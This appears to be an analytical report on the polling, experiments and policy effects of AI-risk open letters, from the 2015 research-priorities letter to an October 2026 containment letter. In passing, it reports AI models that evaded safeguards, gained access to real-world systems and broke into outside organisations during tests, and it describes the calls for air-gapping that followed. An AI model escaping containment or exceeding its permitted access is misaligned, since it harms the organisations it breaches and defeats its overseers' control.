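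Support for a ban also weakens when people can choose something milder. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters heard the strongest objection to each option and preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want to slow AI down but also think the US must develop it faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too.

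None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over AI. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may still choose a candidate because of rents or abortion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* notes that Politico thought its results signalled a "tech-skeptical realignment of American politics". The midterm elections on 3 November will be an early test of that view.

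If voters do punish candidates who favour AI, they may be motivated by electricity prices or jobs rather than the risk of extinction. Signers of letters about superintelligence could therefore gain many allies who mainly want cheaper electricity. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 77% were worried about data centres raising electricity rates, and two governors who had welcomed data centres, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict them over the summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

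### Musk, Meghan and Bannon

Elon Musk was one of thousands who signed the pause letter, but Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign" and PC Gamer a "Musk-signed open letter". Six months later, Semafor and Axios still named Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak before any AI researcher when they introduced the letter. A letter signed by two thousand professors would probably have received less coverage.

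Musk's name also gave critics a reason to discuss his motives. AlgorithmWatch's article accuses him of hyping the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail a high-speed railway in California, and of using AI to divert attention in the same way. His decision to start his own AI company in 2023 made such suspicions easier to believe. But the most detailed objections to the letter, from the Stochastic Parrots authors and from Kapoor and Narayanan, were about its claims and would have applied without him.

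The Superintelligence Statement attracted a more varied group of signatories. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, put Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and the Pope's AI adviser in its headline and mentioned the five Nobel laureates further down. Fortune (2025) named Bannon alongside Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI clearly wanted this mixture, since it mentioned faith leaders and artists in the title of its press release and quoted the actor Stephen Fry.

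Coverage like this made the demand clear, since it is short enough for reporters to print in full, and both outlets also reported FLI's poll. But readers mostly missed the reasoning. The statement doesn't explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, so reporters had to get reasons from the signers. Fry said that it would be a power "we could neither understand nor control", which is a fair summary of the worry, but a sceptic would want to know why he thinks so.

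The polls don't suggest that Bannon's signature mattered most on the right, even though few prominent people there had called for a ban. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax that month, so concern among conservatives might have fallen without people like Bannon. Respondents to FLI's poll put university researchers among the sources they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, which suggests that celebrities attract readers better than they persuade them, though experiments can test this more directly than news coverage can.

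Advocates don't need to be famous to reach a wide audience, either. Scientists and company executives led the list of signers on the CAIS statement, and von der Leyen repeated its wording within four months. Coxon was unknown until he resigned.

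## Experiments on warnings, endorsers and the act of signing

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who reads a warning about AI and whose name is on it. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning or the name must be the reason, which a poll can't establish. But hardly any of these experiments use a real letter. Typically, participants on a survey website read a few headlines or paragraphs and answer questions a few minutes later.

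### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial that sided with the critics who thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in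 the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

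| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
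| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. The correction for multiple comparisons matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without it, they could expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

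Reading about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing it, but there was no consistent sign that it made them worry less about bias or jobs. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes worded the conclusion more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, saying that the long-term discussion is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

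The headlines were more like press coverage of a letter than the letter itself, since participants saw no list of signatories. Participants also saw the headlines only once. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to what advocates want, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result.

A bigger limitation is that the critics were often talking about institutions. A minister with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between two concerns that a newspaper reader can hold at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

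Institutions' actions in 2023 give some indication, though without a control group. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the CAIS statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend over $200 million on present harms.

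The UK's AI Safety Summit is evidence for the other side, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk. The grants may also reflect decisions made before the letters, and ChatGPT made every kind of AI problem more fashionable to fund. These facts make it hard to believe the letters caused support for work on present harms to collapse, but they don't rule out that support would have grown faster without them.

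### Concern without action

Even if extinction warnings don't distract anyone, they may not prompt much action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that these warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilisation. It describes the CAIS statement as the most successful attempt to capture public attention, yet online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

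They blame human psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. The claim about death relies on terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. The claim about personal relevance is more convincing, because in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, some people who rejected the statement said that AI might become a threat but wasn't one yet.

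Nuclear war is a counterexample, since *The Day After*, a 1983 film about it, affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people then alive had lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, extinction warnings should work better once people have seen AI systems do serious damage. The jump in the Existential Risk Observatory's poll after the rogue AI incidents of summer 2026 would fit this.

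Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by contacting their representative. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

This method is good at ranking messages, but a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades anyone. Participants also only had to say what would move them. In the focus groups, people who were deeply worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

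Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, to tell different groups about different harms from AI and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. The experiment had 3,467 British participants. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so an online experiment can prompt at least a small action.

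The two studies' results differ on jobs, perhaps because of the different countries or methods, but match on extinction. They also suggest that the harm that worries people most isn't necessarily the one that gets them to act. *Monthly contestation updates* (The Contentious Politics of AI Network, 2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare, not damage to the environment, caused the most concern in the lab's research.

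Behaviour outside the experiments is consistent with their results. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026, which its organisers called a major step forward. A petition against a single proposed data centre in Pennsylvania got more than 1,800 signatures. But the people who lived near that site had far more to gain from winning and a much clearer idea of what winning meant.

The CAIS statement could still have suited its organisers' aim, which was to get researchers and officials to take extinction seriously. A text can do that without moving anyone to protest. Organisers who want protests should probably start with something else, or at least make the catastrophe more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several AI stories was about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only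 hypothetical one, so people can respond to something that hasn't happened if they can picture it happening to someone.

### Changing the name on the warning

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied which signatories readers see on an AI letter, for instance by showing some readers the CAIS statement with Geoffrey Hinton's name and others the same statement with Sam Altman's name or no name. The closest evidence is YouGov's poll on the pause letter, in which support was about the same whether or not the question mentioned the signers. But the versions of the question also differed in other ways, and none tested individual names.

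In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the messenger. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text on AI's environmental benefits or harms, attributed to a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The positive text raised it by 20 or 21 points, depending on the source. The messenger made a difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, which was whether participants preferred a fridge with AI.

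Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of household heating, in which the choice among four kinds of messenger made no difference but the content of the message did. Both results suggest that organisers spend too much effort on names and too little on text. However, the news outlet in the AI experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups were in effect hearing from scientists. The participants also didn't know the messengers, as they might know a signer such as Hinton.

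In the same experiment, people who read about AI's energy use also became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. A warning about one harm seems to make people more suspicious of AI as a whole, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

A long list of names also shows readers that many experts agree. Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of message directly with 10,527 people in 27 countries, using the statement that 97% of climate scientists believe humans are causing climate change. The statement improved people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own belief in climate change rose by at most 0.10 and their worry by 0.05, and there was no direct effect on support for public action. A list of AI researchers would probably have weaker effects, since it can't show what share of the field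 agrees. But most participants had heard about climate change for decades, so they may have been harder to persuade.

An informal poll about AI found that citing expert opinion can backfire. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research project AI Impacts asked people for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each person one argument, and asked again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that this was because the argument implied that experts put the danger at around 5%. Participants' average estimate was already 24%, so many would have found the experts reassuring.

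If that explanation is right, the CAIS statement benefits from giving no number. A signer whose estimate is 5% and a reader whose estimate is 20% can both agree with it, and the reader has no reason to lower hers. But the poll is weak evidence. About two-thirds of participants in the main round gave the same answer before and after, and participants rated a decoy argument about AI's contribution to music at least as compelling as most of the real ones.

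Evidence about famous people is even thinner. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten media items, including videos of Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment on the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and some participants may have raised their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

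The CNN segment seemed especially effective, and one commenter thought this was due to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the segment is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article about Hawking had unremarkable results. The items differed in length, format and argument, and only 50 people viewed each one, so the study can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

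*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same weakness, but it at least used the exact wording of the CAIS statement. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after a talk at Harvard, the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But 93% had agreed to some degree before the talk, and people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are not the ones organisers most need to persuade.

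Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) ran a better experiment on fame, in public health. They persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million followers in total, to let the researchers randomise when their Twitter accounts promoted vaccination. Users were much more likely to pass on a message if they could see that a celebrity had written it, but less likely to share it if it cited a source. The evidence that the campaign changed people's beliefs was only suggestive. The finding about sharing fits with the press coverage of the letters' celebrity signers. However, promoting vaccination did not lead people to question the celebrities' business interests, whereas people did question Musk's.

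The evidence that endorsers sway partisans on AI is only correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than others to want safeguards in AI moderation, which matches what those parties' leaders say. Voters may be taking cues from politicians, but they may also choose parties that already share their views. An inexpensive experiment could show conservatives the Superintelligence Statement, randomly including or omitting Steve Bannon's name. This would show whether signatures like his are worth the trouble they cause with everyone else.

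### Does signing lead to more?

Campaigners often hope that people who sign something will later do more, and a classic experiment supports this hope. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About one in six agreed if nobody had approached them before, compared with nearly half of those whom another experimenter had earlier asked to sign a petition for safer driving. Each group had only about two dozen households.

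One worry is that signing makes people feel they have done enough. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, found that this depends on whether others can see the gesture. In one of their field studies, they offered people a free poppy, which Canadians wear to honour war veterans. Some wore it openly, and others received it in an envelope. Those who got the envelope donated more when they were later asked for money.

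They found similar results for other kinds of token support, such as petitions and Facebook groups. They argue that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, so they have less reason to help afterwards. A private gesture can't satisfy that wish, so it makes people think about their own values and want to live up to them. The effect also depended on how connected people felt to the cause and how well it matched their values.

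Open letters create common knowledge only if the signatures are public. If Kristofferson and colleagues are right, the publicity that encourages readers may make some signers less likely to take further action. The anonymous signers of Pacing the Frontier would then be more likely to act again than those who gave their names. But people who hide their names from an employer have other reasons to keep quiet afterwards, so comparing the two groups wouldn't settle whether signing publicly discourages further action.

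Later findings are mixed. Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) studied a Facebook campaign to save Darfur that had over a million members, and found that more than 99% never donated through it and most recruited nobody. This shows that joining meant little, but not that it reduced giving, because most members would probably have given nothing anyway. In an experiment on gun control petitions, Lee and Hsieh (2013) found that people who signed were more likely to give to a related charity afterwards, while people who chose not to sign gave more to an unrelated one.

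These studies all involved ordinary people and small favours, so they may apply to members of the public who signed the Superintelligence Statement online, but they are a poor guide to how Hinton or Yoshua Bengio would behave. A researcher who has spent years on AI safety is unlikely to stop because he has signed a letter about it. The risk is greater for an executive who signs mainly to look responsible, since by this account a public signature satisfies that motive.

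### Codes and oaths

Signed principles and pledges are also supposed to change what the signer does at work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision. Participants who were told to consider the code did not make detectably different decisions from the control group.

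This experiment is the closest match to the Asilomar Principles, but it doesn't show that such norms are useless. With only 168 participants, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and codes may influence people slowly through training and workplace culture. The participants also read the code without promising to follow it, so the result applies more to principles on a website than to a pledge.

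A famous 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Its authors and others tried to reproduce the effect in 2020 and failed. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

A much larger study has since given promises better support. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) asked 21,506 people in the UK and the US to play a game in which they earned money and could keep more of it by lying about their taxes. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect.

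The people who took an oath were about to make a single decision, on their own, for a small amount of money. A company's pledge has to last through changes of staff and strategy, and breaking it may be worth billions, so an oath that works in a tax game could easily fail in a company. But the study shows that a promise without a penalty can change behaviour, and that whether it does can depend on the wording. Neither the experts nor the laypeople whom Zickfeld and colleagues asked could predict which oaths would work best, so organisers probably can't tell how well a pledge will work by reading the draft.

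## Tracing letters into research funding, laws and government decisions

A letter that barely changes public opinion can still matter if it persuades the few people who decide where money goes or what a law contains. These people also leave better evidence than the public does. They give speeches, publish drafts and explain their votes, so researchers can often check what they had decided before a letter came out.

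### Four tests

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to look for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect in a single case, rather than comparing many cases statistically. For a letter, it helps to ask whether the decision-maker cited it, whether the timing fits, whether the decision matches what the signers wanted, and whether other causes explain the decision less well.

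The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished hoop tests, which a true explanation must pass but a false one may also pass, from smoking-gun tests, which a false explanation would rarely pass. Timing is a hoop test. If a government announced a plan before a letter appeared, the letter didn't cause the plan, though it may have changed the details. Whether officials cited the letter is closer to a smoking-gun test, but officials also quote letters to justify decisions they had already made.

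Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a letter influenced a certain minister. She expects a policy announcement to follow soon after a letter 90% of the time when the letter had influence. Because ministers announce AI policies so often, she expects the same timing 60% of the time when it had none. Seeing an announcement soon after the letter therefore raises her estimate only to 27%. If she also expects ministers to cite a letter 40% of the time when it influenced them and 10% of the time when it didn't, a citation raises her estimate further, to 60%.

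The table grades each link. "Strong" means the decision-maker cited the letter and no other cause explains the decision equally well. "Partial" means the letter probably affected the timing or wording of a decision that was already likely, or support for it. "Weak" means the decision would probably have been much the same without the letter.

| Letter or principles | Decision | Cited? | Timing fits? | Content matches? | Rival causes | Link |
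|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter (2015) | Grant programme funded by Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Strong |
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | California's resolution ACR 215 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Strong |
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | Later California AI laws | No known case | Loosely | Loosely | Strong | Weak |
| Autonomous-weapons letters (2015, 2017) | UN talks | Unclear | No, talks began earlier | Partly | Strong | Weak |
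| Pause letter (2023) | EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Strong | Partial |
| CAIS statement (2023) | Bletchley summit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Strong | Partial |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | World leaders' call of September 2026 | No known case | Yes | Partly | Strong | Weak |
| ControlAI's parliamentary statement (2025) | Bill to ban superintelligence | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Strong | Partial |
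| Containment letter (2026) | International body and incident register | No decision yet | Too early | Too early | Strong | Weak so far |

### A grant programme and a resolution

FLI published the research-priorities letter in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, together with a document listing research problems. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was giving the money because he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were saying that safety was important. FLI then invited proposals for making AI more robust or beneficial rather than just more capable, the distinction the letter had drawn. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July FLI awarded about $7 million, some of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to 37 of them.

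The link between the letter and the funding is about as well documented as any, but Musk didn't need much persuading. He had attended the conference, advised FLI, signed the letter himself and compared AI to summoning a demon the year before. He would probably have funded something similar anyway. The letter may have mattered more to the applicants, since a computer scientist could now ask for money to study AI safety without seeming eccentric. FLI both organised the letter and distributed the grants, so nobody had to convince a sceptical official.

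In 2018, California's legislature passed ACR 215, a resolution that supported the Asilomar Principles by name as guiding values for AI development and policy, so its link to the principles is direct. But a concurrent resolution doesn't go to the governor and has no legal force. Legislators could support it without imposing a duty on anyone, which may be why the vote was unanimous.

No later California law seems to have resulted from the resolution. The closest match is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its opening findings credit an expert group that Newsom had convened and don't mention Asilomar. In the seven years between the resolution and the law, ChatGPT came out and the legislature passed a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed. Most of the legislators who voted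 in 2018 would have heard about AI by 2025 without the resolution, though one could still argue that it made legislators more comfortable with the subject.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The letters on autonomous weapons did not start the UN talks. Countries first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, fourteen months before FLI's first letter, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been pressing for a ban since 2013. Countries set up a formal group of governmental experts in December 2016, after the first letter, but they had already held three years of informal meetings. The company founders who signed the second letter, in August 2017, welcomed the group and asked it to work harder.

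There is no treaty on autonomous weapons that the letters could have helped to produce. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a week of negotiations ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of FLI complained that countries had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", because the expert group can recommend one.

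In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Most governments were already persuaded, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Thousands of signatures from AI researchers could help win over a government that has no such weapons, but they give a military power little reason to give up an advantage.

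FLI has also gone well beyond letters on this issue. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers there called for treaty negotiations to begin at the November conference, but the negotiations didn't begin. It's not surprising that letters didn't achieve what a direct appeal from ministers could not.

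### The EU's AI Act and the Bletchley summit

On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date of the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded with their own open letter. They shared some of FLI's concerns but found parts of its letter alarmist. They promised to use the Act to set rules for very powerful AI, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit. The signers included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's two lead negotiators.

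But they were already drafting those rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific provisions on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. National governments added some in December 2022. Benifei and Tudorache circulated their own draft obligations in mid-March 2023, about a week before the pause letter. FLI had lobbied for such provisions since 2021, so its influence on the Act may have come more from two years of meetings and position papers than from the letter.

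The final Act partly matches what the pause letter's signers asked for. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules are oversight of highly capable systems, which the signers requested, but no draft contained the pause they also wanted. They had asked for liability for harm caused by AI too, but the Commission dropped its proposed directive on that subject in 2025.

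The letter may have helped the rules survive. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding obligations on the most general models with self-regulation, and the Parliament's negotiators resisted. Negotiators who had publicly promised strict rules for powerful AI would have found it embarrassing to give in. But they could also point to ChatGPT's sudden popularity, and would probably have resisted without the letter.

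British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to the CAIS statement within a day or so of its publication, saying that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement appeared, he announced the AI Safety Summit. He quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park.

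Events in the preceding weeks weaken this evidence. In April the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. On 24 May, six days before the CAIS statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting already mentioned "existential threats". All three executives then signed the statement. Sunak had therefore already heard the same message privately from some of the signatories, and it's impossible to tell how much their signatures added. He also wanted Britain to lead on AI, and the European parliamentarians had already raised the idea of a summit.

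The statement probably made it easier for a prime minister to talk about extinction in public. Sunak could quote hundreds of experts instead of having to say that three technology executives had told him AI might kill everyone. Aguirre notes that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. They didn't mention extinction, so their text was milder than the statement, even though the summit's host had just quoted it.

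### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is easier to judge because it set a deadline. It called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI should never do and that people should never do with it. Jackson gives examples such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human intervention. The organisers suggested that countries draft the red lines, scientists publish standards for verifying them, and global forums endorse them by 2026. Governments would then negotiate a binding treaty.

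With five weeks left, governments had no such agreement. The closest was a joint statement by 22 political leaders, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders wanted AI companies to accept mandatory testing and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement doesn't define those thresholds and isn't binding. Germany, Canada and Australia signed it, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not.

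A capability threshold that triggers a meeting is much weaker than a red line that nobody may cross, but the two ideas are clearly related. In the same month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was pushing for "red lines" by name, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But diplomats used that phrase long before 2025, so his using it doesn't show that he got it from the call. The 22 leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. Those incidents are a more obvious reason for acting in September 2026 than a letter from the previous year.

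The red-lines signers' deadline has in effect slipped already. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet his timetable, they could finish almost a year after the signers' date. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados whose call to action was mostly for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

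Heads of government have begun to publish open letters themselves, which is an odd result because they are the people the red-lines signers were addressing, and they have powers that scientists don't. Signing a call for somebody to explore an institution is the weakest tool available to them.

### Signing and lobbying in Westminster

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, asked British parliamentarians for meetings, explained the risk in person, and then asked them to support a short statement. It briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 had signed. The statement echoes the wording of the one from CAIS. Its signatories warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

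This list is more informative than most because anyone can work out what share of the group signed. The two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,500 members, so a hundred signers would be about 7%, or somewhat less without the members of the devolved legislatures. Signing still took little commitment, since British politicians put their names to a lot of things. But the signers can also ask ministers questions, propose amendments and vote.

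Some of them soon had a bill to vote on. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that somebody could use to build such a system. The bill is a real attempt to turn the demand in FLI's Superintelligence Statement into law, because it defines superintelligence and the statement did not. However, a court might struggle to decide whether a system that doesn't exist yet could neutralise the authorities.

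Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The earlier statement, which asked for regulation rather than a ban, had more signers. That fits the idea that weaker demands attract more signatures, but ControlAI had also spent over a year collecting names for the earlier statement, so the two totals are only loosely comparable.

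The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. MPs who aren't ministers often use such bills to raise awareness, and the bills rarely become law. Still, Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, another MP, from Plaid Cymru, planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to argue for restricting superintelligence and seeking an international agreement.

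Burnham later did part of what the 70 lawmakers had asked. He told a parliamentary committee that AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year and that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The timing and some of the content are consistent with the lawmakers having influenced him, though he proposed guardrails rather than a ban. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and with the heads of AI labs. He also asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, so by his own account the letter that influenced him came from officials who test the models. He has an obvious reason to prefer that account, since prime ministers like to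 appear to follow expert advice rather than pressure from backbenchers.

ControlAI probably deserves much of the credit for the bill, because it wrote the text. It is harder to say how much credit the signatures deserve. They may have helped ControlAI find sympathetic MPs and reassured Sobel that he would have company, but private meetings could have achieved some of this without a public list. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, describes how the group shared a draft bill with US congressional offices from both parties. He cites the Superintelligence Statement as a sign of political momentum, noting that its signatories include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A lobbyist can use a list like that to open a conversation with either party, even if nobody in the office would otherwise have noticed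 it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced their own bill to ban superintelligence.

### The containment letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 more than 400 researchers in AI and computer security published a letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said worries about such escapes directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 499 names within a week.

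dpa-AFX quotes their three demands:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". At first they should air-gap these models by default, which means disconnecting them from the internet and other outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving models access to the internet, and keep a record of containment failures.
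- Developers must report those failures to the body, which should eventually make them public.

The first demand is more precise than almost anything in the earlier letters. It specifies who must act and what they must do, and an inspector could check whether a machine has a network connection. But the signers didn't define how capable a model has to be for the demand to apply, or how long "initially" lasts.

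A precise demand about an engineering problem can also appeal to people who disagree about extinction risk. elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* quotes the signers' accusation that the labs' usual security practices amount to irresponsible negligence. Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk, but someone who holds that view still has good reason to want better containment.

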